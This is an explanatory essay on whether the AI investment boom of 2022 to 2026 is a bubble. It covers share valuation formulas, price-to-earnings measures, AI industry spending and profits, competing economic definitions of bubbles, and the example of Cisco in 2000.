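# Whether an AI investment boom can be both profitable and a bubble, and how to tell the difference

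## What a share price assumes about future profits

The AI boom is the surge in spending on computer chips, data centers and AI models that followed the release of ChatGPT in 2022, along with the steep rise in the share prices of the companies involved. By the autumn of 2026 the largest of these companies were reporting large profits. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, earned a net profit of $65.3 billion in the three months to October 25, up from $31.9 billion a year earlier. Amazon (2026), which rents out computing power as well as running its shops, reported the highest operating margin in its history (the profit from running the business, as a share of sales).

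In the same weeks, prominent economists were calling the boom a bubble. *Economists Are Hyperventilating Over the AI Bubble* (Landymore, 2026) quotes an interview in which Gary Gensler, who chaired the US Securities and Exchange Commission from 2021 to 2025, said, "It's already a bubble." Others were less sure. In *bubbel trubbel*, Krugman (2026) said he was "surprisingly uncertain" and asked two fellow economists. Jared Bernstein answered that it was "probably a bubble". Jason Furman said that he takes different sides on different days. He argued that high profits would be hard to keep because customers can easily switch from one AI model to another. But he had also called Tesla's shares a bubble in April 2017, and they have risen about 2,000% since.

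A company can be very profitable while its shares are overpriced. In the simplest of several senses of the word, a bubble is a price well above an asset's fundamental value, meaning what its future cash payments are worth today. Past profits count toward that value only as evidence of future profits and as whatever cash the company still holds. *Has the AI boom turned into a bubble?* (Murray, 2025), written for the fund manager T. Rowe Price, comes close to treating today's profits as a rebuttal to claims of a bubble. Murray argues that investors in the late 1990s bet that internet companies would one day make money, whereas today they bet that very profitable companies will stay that way. The difference is real, but Murray adds the condition that companies can maintain those profits, and the dispute is about whether they can.

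### From future cash to a price

A share is a claim on part of the cash that a company will pay its owners, either as dividends or by buying back its own shares. Money that arrives later is worth less today, because the owner has to wait for it and may never get it. Investors allow for this by discounting. If they require a return of 9% a year, $100 due in one year is worth $91.74 now, since $91.74 invested at 9% grows to $100 in a year. At the same rate, $100 due in ten years is worth $42.24 now, and $100 due in twenty years is worth $17.84.

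The 9% is the cost of capital, or discount rate, which is the yearly return investors demand for holding an asset of a given risk. It is the yield on a safe government bond plus extra return for the risk that the asset earns less than expected. Nobody can observe it directly, which is one reason careful people value the same company differently.

Adding up every future payment sounds hopeless, but there is a shortcut if payments grow at a steady rate. Let *D* be the cash that a share pays next year, *g* the yearly growth of that payment and *r* the required return. The price *P* is then

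*P* = *D*/(1 + *r*) + *D*(1 + *g*)/(1 + *r*)² + *D*(1 + *g*)²/(1 + *r*)³ + …

Each term equals the one before it multiplied by (1 + *g*)/(1 + *r*). As long as *g* is smaller than *r* the terms shrink, and the endless sum comes to *D*/(*r* − *g*). Since *D* is next year's earnings times the fraction that the company pays out, dividing both sides by earnings gives the constant-growth formula:

price ÷ next year's earnings = payout share ÷ (required return − growth)

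Suppose a company pays out 50% of its earnings, and its investors require a 9% return and expect 4% growth. The formula gives 0.50 ÷ (0.09 − 0.04), or 10, so the share should cost ten times next year's earnings. A buyer at that price collects 5% in cash in the first year and gains 4% from growth, for a total of 9%.

If expected growth rises to 6%, the gap in the denominator narrows from five points to three and the multiple rises to 16.7. The price increases by two-thirds with no change in next year's earnings. If investors later go back to expecting 4%, the share loses 40% of its value, even if next year's earnings are exactly as expected. At 7% growth the multiple is 25. Lowering the required return to 7% while growth stays at 4% also gives a multiple of 16.7.

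The return on a company's spending affects its share price because it determines how fast profits can grow. A company that pays out half its earnings and raises no outside money can invest only the other half, so it must earn 8% on that investment to grow by 4% a year. That is less than the 9% its owners require. They would do better if it stopped growing and paid out everything, because the share would then be worth 1 ÷ 0.09, or 11.1 times earnings, instead of 10. Growth of 6% does add value, because it takes a 12% return on new investment. A boom in spending can therefore raise profits every year and still leave shareholders poorer than if the companies had given them the cash.

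The formula also shows that most of a share's value comes from payments more than ten years away. The first ten years of payments account for 37% of the value with 4% growth, and only 24% with 6% growth.

Nvidia's revenue doubled in a year, but no company can grow faster than its required return for ever, so analysts can't put its current growth rate into the formula. Instead, they forecast the fast years one by one and apply the formula from the point where they expect growth to settle. Suppose a company will earn $1 a share next year, then $2, $4 and $8, paying out nothing until the fourth year, when it becomes the steady company with the multiple of 10. The share will be worth $80 at the end of year three, and discounting that for three years at 9% gives about $62 today, so 62 times next year's earnings is a fair price. If earnings stall at $4, the share is worth only about $31 today,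 even though the first year's profit is the same.

Investors can also run the calculation backwards to find the growth a price implies. With the same payout and required return, a multiple of 25 implies growth of 7% a year for ever, which is faster than almost any economy grows. Landoni and Wang, in *Is the stock market really in an "AI bubble"?*, describe how Goldman Sachs did this for the share market in 2025. Prices implied implausibly high dividend growth, though still below the extremes of earlier bubbles such as that of 2000.

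### Three versions of the price-to-earnings ratio

The price-to-earnings ratio, also called the P/E or the multiple, is the share price divided by a year's profit per share. Its three common versions can differ greatly for the same company. For example, a share might cost $200 when the company earned $10 a share last year, analysts expect it to earn $16 next year, and its inflation-adjusted profit averaged $5 a share over the past ten years.

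The trailing P/E uses last year's profit and comes to 20. That profit has actually been earned, but the ratio leaves out growth and includes every one-off item in net profit. Amazon's net profit slipped from $21.2 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $20.7 billion a year later, while its operating profit rose from $17.4 billion to $28.1 billion. Net profit fell mainly because the 2025 figure included $9.5 billion of pre-tax gains on Amazon's investments in Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude.

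The forward P/E uses analysts' forecasts and comes to 12.5, so the share looks much cheaper. Relying on it means accepting the forecast and looking only one year ahead. If the forecast $16 a share turns out to be the top of a cycle and earnings drop back to $8, the buyer has paid 25 times earnings. A forward P/E therefore makes a share look cheapest just before a fall in profits that analysts have failed to foresee.

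The third version, CAPE (cyclically adjusted price-to-earnings ratio), is associated with the economist Robert Shiller. It divides the price by the ten-year average of earnings and comes to 40. Averaging smooths out recessions and boom years, which makes CAPE useful for a whole market. For a company that has grown quickly, the average includes years when the business was much smaller, so CAPE can make a fair price look far too high. The choice of ratio can therefore decide whether shares look overpriced. The Next Web's *The AI rally looks like the dot-com bubble. The companies do not* uses figures from the first half of 2026 to show a CAPE for the US market close to its 2000 peak and a forward P/E for technology shares well below its 2000 peak.

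### Who pays whom

The constant-growth formula requires a forecast of profits, and in the AI industry one company's profit usually comes from another company's spending. The money comes first from businesses and consumers who pay for software that uses AI. Some buy from application companies, which build products such as the coding tool Cursor on other firms' AI models. Others buy directly from the model developers. Some of the largest application sellers also operate in other layers of the industry. Microsoft, for example, sells AI through its office software and rents out computing power. Landymore describes business customers that set tighter limits on their use of AI, or mixed in cheaper Chinese models, after some of them ran up exorbitant costs.

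Much of this money goes to the AI labs, the companies that develop the leading models. Anthropic's revenue reached $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. But the company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, most of it an accounting charge on notes that had risen in value. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the company as attributing the operating loss to $5.0 billion of computing power rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation program. Without stock-based pay and the donation charges, Nolan reports,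 Anthropic had an operating margin of 15%.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is further from profit. It had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest quarter (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*). *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at 1.7 times OpenAI's, which would make OpenAI's about $10 billion, less than its loss. The article also puts the cash OpenAI will use up in 2026 at $45 billion, 80% more than the company expected at the start of the year. Investors cover the shortfall. A company without earnings has no meaningful P/E, so a buyer of its shares is paying entirely for profits expected in later years.

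Most of what the labs spend goes on computing power. Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and about $121.3 billion of that is due to Google's cloud business. Google's parent company Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle are hyperscalers, companies that run very large data centers. Renting out this capacity is profitable. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, made an operating profit of $17.8 billion on sales of $46.0 billion in the third quarter. Meta instead uses its computers mainly to sell more advertising.

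Serving these customers requires a lot of capital expenditure, or capex, which is spending on things that last for years, such as chips and data centers. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together had more than $210 billion of capex in the third quarter, 84% more than a year before (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). Amazon alone plans $220 billion for 2026, up from $128 billion in 2025 (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects AWS sales to grow by 40% in each of the next two years.

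Accountants spread the cost of capex over the asset's expected life, and the yearly charge against profit is called depreciation. A company that buys $10 billion of chips and expects them to last five years charges $2 billion a year, although it pays the full $10 billion at the start. If the chips last only three years, the charge should be $3.3 billion a year, and the company has been overstating its profit. Landoni and Wang report that estimates of chip life range from three to six years.

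Free cash flow avoids the guess about chip life. It is the cash that the business brings in, minus capex. Amazon's operations produced $168.3 billion in the twelve months to September 2026, but its spending on property and equipment was so large that free cash flow came to minus $42.4 billion. The company had a record operating margin and was running down its cash at the same time. Its biggest rivals differ a good deal, as the third-quarter figures that 王 (2026), in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*, collected from company reports show, though the companies do not all define the terms alike:

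| Company | Cloud revenue | Growth on a year earlier | Free cash flow | Planned capex for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $46.0bn | 39% | −$33.5bn | $220bn |
| Microsoft (Azure) | $33.2bn | 48% | +$18.6bn | $170bn |
| Alphabet | $30.7bn | 103% | −$9.1bn | $195–205bn |
| Meta | none reported | – | −$2.1bn | $135–145bn |

Negative free cash flow does not necessarily mean that an investment has failed, since a data center brings in money for years after the builder has paid for it. An industry practitioner told 王 that what matters is whether later revenue will cover depreciation, running costs, interest and the next round of equipment. The rating agency S&P Global expects six of the largest builders to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027, and to recover only by 2029.

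Hyperscalers both compete with and rent from smaller data center operators such as CoreWeave and Nebius, which buy AI chips and rent them out. Meta signed a $27 billion deal for capacity from Nebius. These operators borrow heavily, and Gensler is most pessimistic about them. In an interview reported by the Chinese news agency 财联社 in *前SEC主席重磅研判：AI确是泡沫，或在2028年大选前破裂并引发衰退* (2026), he expects the big technology companies to survive but thinks firms that rent out computing power to AI developers could go bankrupt, because their debts leave them exposed to any change in demand.

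Nvidia, one of the chip makers at the end of the chain, had revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter and kept 56% of it as net profit. Its data center sales consisted of $60.1 billion to hyperscalers and $47.5 billion to AI clouds, industrial firms and other businesses, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to its shareholders, or 43% of its net profit, which is the payout share in the constant-growth formula. Its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion.

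Nvidia records the full price of a chip as revenue around the time it ships, while the buyer spreads the cost over several years. As long as orders keep rising, the two companies' combined profit stays ahead of what AI users have paid. Scott Galloway, a New York University professor cited by 财联社, argues that the demand behind trillions of dollars of AI infrastructure comes increasingly from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that a cut in the big developers' spending could hurt chip makers, data center operators and lenders at the same time.

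## What economists mean by a bubble

People who call the AI boom a bubble can mean different things. Gensler worries most about indebted firms that rent out computing power, Furman doubts that AI companies can keep their customers, and others compare what the industry spends with what it earns. The term has six common meanings. Company profits matter in only some of them, so two people can agree on every figure in Nvidia's accounts and still disagree about whether the boom is a bubble.

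### Price above value

Most economists compare the price of an asset, *P*, with its fundamental value, *F*. The bubble is the difference:

*B* = *P* − *F*

*What Is an Economic Bubble?* (2026), an explainer from the St. Louis Fed, one of the US central bank's regional banks, uses "bubble" only for prices far above intrinsic value. Economists disagree about how large the gap must be. *What are Asset Price Bubbles?* (Baumann and Janischewski, 2025), a survey of the research, quotes some who count any gap between price and value and others who count only large, lasting ones.

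Profits enter this definition only through *F*, which depends on future payments. The steady company from the previous section, with a fair multiple of 10, is worth $100 a share if it will earn $10 a share next year. If the shares cost $250, the bubble is $150 a share, but the company is just as profitable as it would be at $100. A loss-making company can also be underpriced. Suppose a company will lose money for three years, and its owners must put in $1 a share at the end of each year, after which the share will be worth $80. At a 9% required return, the share is worth about $59 today, so it is a bargain at $40.

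Investors disagree about the future, so each may have a different *F*. Baumann and Janischewski describe a strict version, from the economist Gadi Barlevy, that avoids choosing among these values. An asset is unambiguously overpriced if it costs more than anyone in the market would pay for it knowing they could never sell it.

### Buying in order to sell

That condition leads to a second definition, which the economist Joseph Stiglitz gave in 1990. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) summarizes it this way: a price contains a bubble if it is high today because investors expect it to be higher tomorrow, rather than because of fundamentals. Brunnermeier's dictionary entry *Bubbles* (2008) likewise traces bubbles to owners who believe they can resell an asset at an even higher price.

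Most shareholders plan to sell eventually, so planning to sell is not enough to make a bubble. Someone who expects a higher price next year because profits will be higher is still relying on the company. In a bubble of Stiglitz's kind, each buyer relies on the next to pay more, regardless of the company's profits. Shares in a very profitable company can therefore be in such a bubble as easily as shares in a worthless one.

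Stiglitz's definition of a bubble is narrower than a price above fundamental value. Investors might sincerely expect a chip maker's profits to grow by 7% a year for ever, pay 25 times earnings and plan to hold the shares for life. If growth turns out to be 4%, they will have paid too much, but not because they hoped to resell. Whether the price was above fundamental value when they bought depends on whether 7% was a reasonable forecast at the time. Murray's case for AI shares is also a forecast about profits. Evidence that investors believe it would count against a bubble in Stiglitz's sense, but would not show that the price is right.

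Investors' motives are hard to observe, but EconoFact's economic history briefing *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) suggests watching for popular shares whose prices depend mainly on hopes of further short-term gains. Under some conditions, even rational investors will knowingly overpay if they expect to resell before the price falls.

Eugene Fama, a University of Chicago economist who shared the 2013 Nobel prize, thinks people use the word "bubble" far too loosely. In his Nobel lecture, he interpreted the word, as used by people who want regulators to act against bubbles, to mean "an irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline". Predictability matters most to him, and CIO's *You Can’t Spot a Bubble, So Don’t Even Try, Says Eugene Fama* quotes him as insisting that a bubble must have "a predictable ending". He told the magazine about a group of Stanford professors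 who identified bubbles in charts of agricultural prices, then learned that the numbers were random.

Fama's test for a bubble also doesn't depend on a company's earnings. He asks whether anyone could have predicted that its shares would fall, and he believes that the research shows no reliable case. Engsted (2014) replies in *Fama on bubbles* that this rules out only one kind of bubble. An overpriced share might have the same small chance of collapsing every month and rise fast enough in the meantime to compensate its holders for the risk. Nobody could then predict the collapse, and average returns would look normal. Engsted's logic is right, but Fama's test still matters in practice because a regulator who can't predict a fall has little reason to act against a rise.

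### Manias and explosive prices

The economic historian Charles Kindleberger drew on historical episodes in *Manias, Panics, and Crashes* (1978) to describe a bubble as a rapid and unsustainable rise in price that eventually collapses. *Why Bubbles Occur* (2025), a review published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, gives the examples of the Mississippi and South Sea companies. Their shares rose about tenfold within months in 1719 and 1720 and then lost between 70% and 90% of their peak value.

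Kindleberger and the economist Hyman Minsky both explain bubbles mainly through credit. Something new, often a technology, creates a chance to profit. Lenders finance people who want a share of it, their buying pushes prices up, and the higher prices make further loans look safe. When prices turn, lenders take losses and lend less to everyone, including businesses unconnected to the boom. Robert Shiller's definition, which the St. Louis Fed quoted in a 2015 article, emphasizes enthusiasm instead of credit. News of rising prices excites investors, and the excitement spreads from person to person along with stories that might justify the prices.

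Profits do matter in the credit version, and a boom usually begins with real ones. Minsky sorted borrowers by whether their income covers both interest and principal, interest alone, or neither. Borrowers in the last group need rising asset prices or new loans to pay off their existing debts. A company can therefore be profitable before interest and still be part of a mania if it has borrowed more than its income can support. Wang and Chen think this version will apply to AI if data center spending comes to depend heavily on debt, or if circular financing, in which a supplier funds its own customers, becomes large. In May 2026 they saw nothing like the household borrowing of past housing bubbles.

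The weak point of Kindleberger's definition is the word "unsustainable". *Why Bubbles Occur* points out that one event may raise demand for an asset and a different event may later reduce it, so a fall does not prove that the rise was a mistake. Many steep rises have not ended in a crash. The definition is easiest to apply after prices have collapsed, when it is of little use to investors.

Statisticians have tried to detect bubbles earlier by looking for explosive growth in prices. A common method estimates how this month's ratio of price to dividends depends on last month's. If the coefficient is below 1, a ratio above its usual level tends to fall back, and if it is exactly 1, there is no such tendency. If it is above 1, the gap tends to widen, and the series is called explosive. Engsted estimated the coefficient for US shares at 1.008, with a standard error of 0.003, using monthly data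 from 1881 to the market's peak in April 2000. At that rate a gap widens by about 10% a year. He found the same pattern when he ended the data at any date from July 1997 to May 2002. Earlier studies, which lacked data from the late 1990s, had not found it, so the evidence depends heavily on one boom.

Other researchers, including the physicist Didier Sornette, look for prices whose growth rate keeps rising. Grantham's investment firm, GMO, uses a simpler rule, described in *Valuing AI* (Grantham, 2026). It defines a bubble as any price more than two standard deviations above its long-term trend after inflation. If prices followed a bell curve around their trend, they would be that high only about 2% of the time. In January 2026 Grantham wrote that the US market had been above this threshold for a prolonged period. But GMO found that a few of the more than 300 such cases were genuine shifts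 to a new price level, including oil after 1970.

Tests on price alone leave out profits. Nvidia's quarterly profit doubled in a year, so its share price could have doubled with no change in its price-to-earnings ratio, and a test on price might still have signaled a bubble. Engsted concedes that the fundamentals of individual companies can grow explosively, as those of some internet companies may have done in the 1990s. Testing the ratio of price to earnings or dividends is better, but that ratio may also rise because investors correctly foresee a jump in profits.

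### Which definitions researchers use

To find out how common each definition is, Baumann and Janischewski searched Scopus, a database of academic papers, in December 2021 for English-language articles on asset bubbles with more than 15 citations. They found 122. Each of them classified every paper separately, and then they talked through their disagreements. Twelve papers discussed bubbles without defining them, and the other 110 divided as follows:

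| What the definition uses | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental value only | 73 | 66% |
| Fundamental value and the behavior of the price | 19 | 17% |
| The behavior of the price only | 16 | 15% |
| A list of historical episodes | 2 | 2% |

Of the 110 papers, 92 (84%) compare price with fundamental value, but their definitions of that value differ. Only 41 use expected future cash flows. Another 27 take the value as given, which is convenient for modeling how traders behave but doesn't help in judging a real share. Others use book value, estimates from supply and demand, or an average of the asset's own past prices. Among all the papers that use price behavior, 31 include a rise in the definition and only 11 include a crash. The full range of definitions is probably wider, since the citation threshold may have excluded rarer ones.

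These differences can reverse a policy recommendation. When a central bank cuts interest rates, investors discount future payments less heavily and *F* goes up. The cut may therefore shrink a bubble defined as price above value, but it worsens one defined as a steep rise in price, so under that second definition the bank should raise rates instead.

In everyday use, an AI bubble means that companies are spending much more on AI than they currently earn from it. The survey has no category for this. It is closer to a different problem, overbuilding.

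### Overbuilding

Overbuilding means spending on more physical capacity than customers will pay for, whatever happens to share prices. EconoFact makes the same distinction. In a financial bubble, investors' hopes of rising prices push an asset's price well above its underlying value. In what it calls a bubble in the real economy, companies race to be first with a new network and build far more than anyone needs, "at least for the immediate future".

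Price bubbles can occur where nobody builds anything. Brunnermeier describes a 1988 experiment in which Smith, Suchanek and Williams had people trade an asset that paid a random dividend in each of 15 periods, with odds that everyone knew. If the average dividend were $1, the asset would be worth $15 at the start and $1 less after each payment. Prices rose at first even though the asset's value was falling.

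Overbuilding can also happen without a price bubble. A company might spend $10 billion on data centers that will earn rents with a present value of only $6 billion. If investors understand this, they will value the company $4 billion lower, and its shares will be priced correctly even though it has wasted $4 billion. The company may still be profitable overall if its other businesses earn enough, so profits don't rule out overbuilding either.

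Price bubbles and overbuilding usually go together, as EconoFact notes. *Why Bubbles Occur* explains that prices above fundamental value encourage people to produce assets that cost more than they are worth. If investors will pay $1.50 for a claim on a data center for every dollar it costs to build, the developer profits even if the future rents are worth only 80 cents. Such a cycle can end in a crisis, as the US railroad boom did in 1873. Companies borrowed heavily to lay track until there were more railroad bonds for sale than investors wanted. Many railroads went bankrupt, one of the biggest banks in New York failed with them, and a financial panic followed.

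The public may still gain from what the builders leave behind. Jared Bernstein, who told Krugman that AI was "probably a bubble", has also argued that some bubbles help long-term growth. *Economic Bubbles Can Be Constructive* (Bernstein, Kovvali and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes constructive from destructive bubbles by their effect on the economy, so a constructive bubble can still ruin the investors who paid for it.

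### Nobody can observe fair value

A share's price is observable, but its fundamental value has to be estimated with a model. Suppose a company pays out half its earnings and its shares cost 25 times next year's earnings. An analyst who requires a 9% return and expects 4% growth calculates a fair price of 10 times earnings, so the shares appear to cost two and a half times their fundamental value. A second analyst, who also requires 9% but expects 7% growth, calculates a fair price of 25 times earnings and sees no bubble. A third expects only 4% growth but accepts a 6% return because the company seems so safe, and also gets 25. All three use the same accounts, and they can't tell from this year's profit who is right.

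*Efficient Capital Markets* (Fama, 1991) argues that market efficiency, the idea that prices fully reflect available information, cannot be tested on its own because it "must be tested jointly with some model of equilibrium". Such a model gives the return that investors should expect for a given risk. If a price differs from the model's value, either the market is wrong or the model is. Fama calls this the joint-hypothesis problem. In an interview with Walker, *Eugene Fama — For Whom is the Market Efficient?*, he said more simply that a tester has to "take a stance on what the price should be".

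Even a crash does not prove that there was a bubble. Investors may accept low returns in good times, which pushes prices up, and demand higher returns when the outlook worsens, which brings prices down. On a chart, this would look just like a bubble bursting. Fama concluded that price history alone is not enough to distinguish irrational bubbles from rational changes in the return that investors require.

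Two economists encountered this problem with AI in November 2026. In *Connecting Stock Market to Labor Market During the AI Boom*, published by the San Francisco Fed, Lansing (2026) reported that four economic variables can account for most of the rise in the US market's CAPE since 2022. The most important is the noncyclical rate of unemployment, the rate that would remain without a boom or a recession. Lansing suggests that employers may value the future benefits of a new worker much as investors value the future cash from a share.

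A week later, Krugman (2026) called AI a bubble in *Pop! Goes the Bubble*, though with less confidence than he had felt about housing twenty years earlier. He said that projections of AI spending and revenue were "riddled with huge uncertainty" and that he did not know the technology or the markets well enough to make his own. Instead he used the Buffett indicator, the total market value of US shares divided by GDP, which at the end of September was well above its dot-com peak.

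Calculating Krugman's ratio requires no forecast, but judging it too high requires a view of what is normal. He allows that faster economic growth, or a bigger share of national income for profits, could justify a higher ratio. He replies that today's leading AI companies may not be the ones to earn those profits, because cheaper competitors are catching up with them. That reply relies on the kind of forecast he had hoped to avoid, in this case about the AI industry. Lansing's approach has a different limitation. It relates the variables to the prices investors paid from 1961 onward, including those of the late 1990s. A good fit shows that today's prices are in line with past behavior, which may have included overpaying.

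The idea of a bubble can still be useful despite the joint-hypothesis problem. In a laboratory, the experimenter sets an asset's fundamental value and can measure exactly how far the price departs from it. *Why Bubbles Occur* compares fundamental value with potential output, the amount an economy would produce if prices adjusted freely. Central banks cannot observe potential output either, but they still find it useful in setting policy.

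Another approach is to wait. Baumann and Janischewski describe Jeremy Siegel's proposal to compare an old price with the discounted dividends that shareholders later received. In his examples that takes about 27 years, so by that rule the prices of March 2000 can be judged in 2027.

Wang and Chen try to reach a provisional answer sooner by subtracting the logarithm of a modeled value from the logarithm of the price. The result is the logarithm of 25/10, or about 0.92, for the analyst who thought 10 a fair multiple, and zero for the other two. A high figure does not prove a bubble, since the model may omit businesses the company has yet to start. Wang and Chen consider a high figure stronger evidence if it persists and grows while prices rise explosively, investors are euphoric and revenue is weak. They claim that their approach is less exposed to the failings of any single method, but not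 that it escapes the joint-hypothesis problem.

### Spending ahead of income

The everyday definition compares capital expenditure with revenue and leaves out share prices. If every AI share lost half its value tomorrow, the gap between spending and revenue would be the same. The definition is attractive partly because both figures are in company reports, and comparing them takes no discount rate and no guess about the distant future.

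The gap is also misleading for any infrastructure that companies build before there is demand for it. Suppose a project costs $100, sits unused for two years and then earns $16 a year, after running costs, for 15 years. At a 9% required return, that income is worth about $109 today, so the project is worth building. But after its first two years, it will have cost $100 and earned nothing.

Fast growth in investment can produce a wide gap between spending and income even if all the equipment is in use. Suppose a machine costs $100 and earns $30 at the end of each of the next five years, a return of about 15% a year. A company that doubles its purchases every year will earn only 29% of what it spends each year, although every machine pays for itself. If its purchases level off, its income will climb to 150% of its spending within five years. The hyperscalers' capital expenditure has grown so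 fast that one would expect a wide gap whether their investments were good or bad.

People who point to the gap can answer that a railroad that opens ten years too early still has most of its life ahead of it, whereas an AI chip may last only three to six years. In the example above, five years of income from the $100 machine are worth about $117 today at a 9% required return. If the machine has no customers for the first two years, the remaining three years of income are worth only $64. So when the gap comes from idle chips, later demand will not make up the loss.

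Their other answer is that somebody has to pay the bills until the income arrives. The nineteenth-century railroads needed investors to keep buying their bonds, and many failed when investors stopped, whatever the lines might have earned later. A company can survive being early if it covers the gap with profits from its other businesses, but if it borrows, it is in the position that worried Minsky, and its lenders determine how long it can hold out.

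There was little sign of idle chips in the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic had recently paid a premium for computing power at short notice. But the company was also making an operating loss, and demand for chips will last only as long as companies like Anthropic can pay for them.

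## How a profitable company can be overpriced

The usual reply to talk of an AI bubble is that the companies involved make a lot of money. Jerome Powell, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, made this argument on October 29, 2025, when a reporter asked how much a sudden fall in technology investment would hurt the economy and whether he drew any lessons from the 1990s. Powell said that today's highly valued companies "actually have earnings", whereas the dot-com companies were "ideas rather than companies", according to the transcript in EconomicGreenfield's *Jerome Powell’s October 29, 2025 Press Conference* (2025).

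Powell was comparing two booms, and he did not claim that any share was fairly priced. Minutes earlier, he had declined to judge whether shares were overvalued when another reporter asked. He also said he did not know how the data center investments would work out. Even so, *Powell says that, unlike the dotcom boom, AI spending isn’t a bubble* (Roytburg, 2025) presented his remark as a denial that there was a bubble. Levitan, head of strategy at the trading site investingLive, conceded that Powell had not literally said this, but listed the quarterly profits of Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia and concluded that there was probably no broad AI bubble.

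The argument has two premises:

1. Shares are in a bubble only if the companies that issued them have little or no profit.
2. The highly valued AI companies have large profits.

If both claims are true, AI shares are not in a bubble. The second was true of the companies Levitan listed. The first is a generalization from the 1990s, and it is false even for that decade. Cisco, which makes the routers and switches that carry internet traffic, was briefly the most valuable company in the world in March 2000. It had earned $2.0 billion the previous financial year, and its shares later lost 90% of their value.

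Whether large profits make a bubble less likely depends on how large they are compared with the share price, and on what "profitable" means.

### Three meanings of "profitable"

In the everyday sense, a company is profitable if its revenue exceeds its costs. This is what Powell meant by earnings. These profits are evidence about future profits, but they aren't enough to tell whether a price is fair.

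In a second sense, a company is profitable if its new investments earn more than its cost of capital. Reported profits do not guarantee this, since profits from an old business can hide poor returns on new investments. Investors can also overpay when the new investments do earn enough. Suppose a company builds a data center for $100 million, and the future rents are worth $130 million today. The project adds $30 million to the company's value. If excited investors raise the total price of its shares by $200 million, the increase is $170 million more than the project justifies.

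People also call an investment profitable when its owners have made money on it. Cisco's shares rose about 4,000% between the end of 1994 and March 2000, according to Sherwood News' *After a quarter century, Cisco surpasses dot-com bubble closing high*. Those gains showed that buyers in 1994 had paid a low price, but they were no evidence that the price in 2000 was fair. If a share's price rises fourfold while the company's outlook improves only twofold, its owners have done very well, but the next buyer gets a worse deal than they did.

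### Four companies

Profits and overpricing can occur in any combination:

| | Overpriced | Not overpriced |
|---|---|---|
| **Profitable** | Cisco, March 2000 | Apple, April 2013 |
| **Unprofitable** | Pets.com, February 2000 | Amazon, September 2001 |

Pets.com, an online pet shop, is the kind of company Powell had in mind. It went public at $11 a share in February 2000 and announced nine months later, when its shares were worth pennies, that it was closing. Amazon lost $567 million in 2001, and its shares closed below $6 that September. It made its first annual profit in 2003, and by 2025 its shares had risen more than 500-fold from their September 2001 price.

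Apple was one of the most profitable companies in the world in April 2013, but investors feared that it had run out of growth, and its shares cost only about nine times the past year's earnings. The share price had risen more than fifteenfold by the end of 2025.

These placements are easier to make in hindsight. Amazon might well have failed in 2001, as many online retailers did, so it was a less obvious bargain than its later returns suggest. Still, an investor who assumed that profitable companies were safe and unprofitable ones were not would have favored Cisco in 2000 and avoided Amazon in 2001.

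### How growth can disappoint while profits double

A simpler example makes Cisco's case easier to follow. Suppose a company earns $1 a share this year, pays no dividends and will trade at 20 times its earnings five years from now. Investors require a return of 10% a year and expect earnings to grow by 30% a year.

If earnings start at $1 a share and grow 30% a year, they will reach $3.71 a share after five years. At 20 times earnings, the share will then cost $74.26. Discounted at 10% a year, that price is worth about $46 today, so 46 times current earnings is a fair price if the forecast is right.

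Now suppose that earnings grow by only 15% a year. They still double, to $2.01, and every annual report shows a record profit. But the share will cost only about $40, so someone who paid $46 has lost 13% over five years in which the company did nothing but grow. With other growth rates, the same buyer does as follows:

| Earnings growth per year | Earnings in year 5 | Share price in year 5 | Buyer's return per year | Price that would have been fair |
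|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $3.71 | $74 | 10.0% | $46 |
| 20% | $2.49 | $50 | 1.5% | $31 |
| 15% | $2.01 | $40 | −2.7% | $25 |
| 10% | $1.61 | $32 | −6.9% | $20 |

Earnings have to grow by about 18% a year for the buyer just to break even. The table also makes the generous assumption that investors will still pay 20 times earnings after growth has disappointed them. If they pay only 15 times earnings after five years of 15% growth, the share will sell for about $30 and the buyer will have lost 35%. If earnings grow by 30% a year, they will nearly quadruple in five years, but at 12 times earnings the share will still sell for slightly less than the buyer paid.

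The loss alone does not prove that $46 was too much, since 30% growth may have been the best forecast anyone could make. But suppose well-informed investors had thought 30% and 15% growth equally likely. The average of the two future prices is about $57, which is worth $35.50 today. Buyers at $46 therefore paid about 30% too much, because they had counted on the higher growth rate.

### Cisco from 2000 to 2025

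Cisco's sales grew by an average of nearly 60% a year from 1995 to 2000, helped by its purchases of dozens of smaller companies. On March 27, 2000, its shares closed at $80.06, which valued the company at more than $550 billion. Sherwood News reports that analysts expected sales to grow more than 35% in each of the next two years. One analyst at Credit Suisse First Boston predicted that Cisco would become the first company worth $1 trillion.

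In the financial year that ended in July 2000, Cisco (2000) earned $2.67 billion, or $0.36 a share, on sales that had grown by 55%. The peak share price was 222 times those earnings. Cisco preferred a "pro forma" profit of $0.53 a share, which put the multiple at 151. This figure excluded several items, the largest of them $1.37 billion of charges for unfinished research at companies it had bought. Excluding such charges makes less sense for Cisco than for a company that rarely makes acquisitions, because Cisco bought companies regularly and much of its growth came from them. In August, after the price had fallen to $68, CNNMoney's *Cisco beats Street* (2000) gave a multiple of 128 based on the pro forma figure and reported that people considered this very high for a company of Cisco's size.

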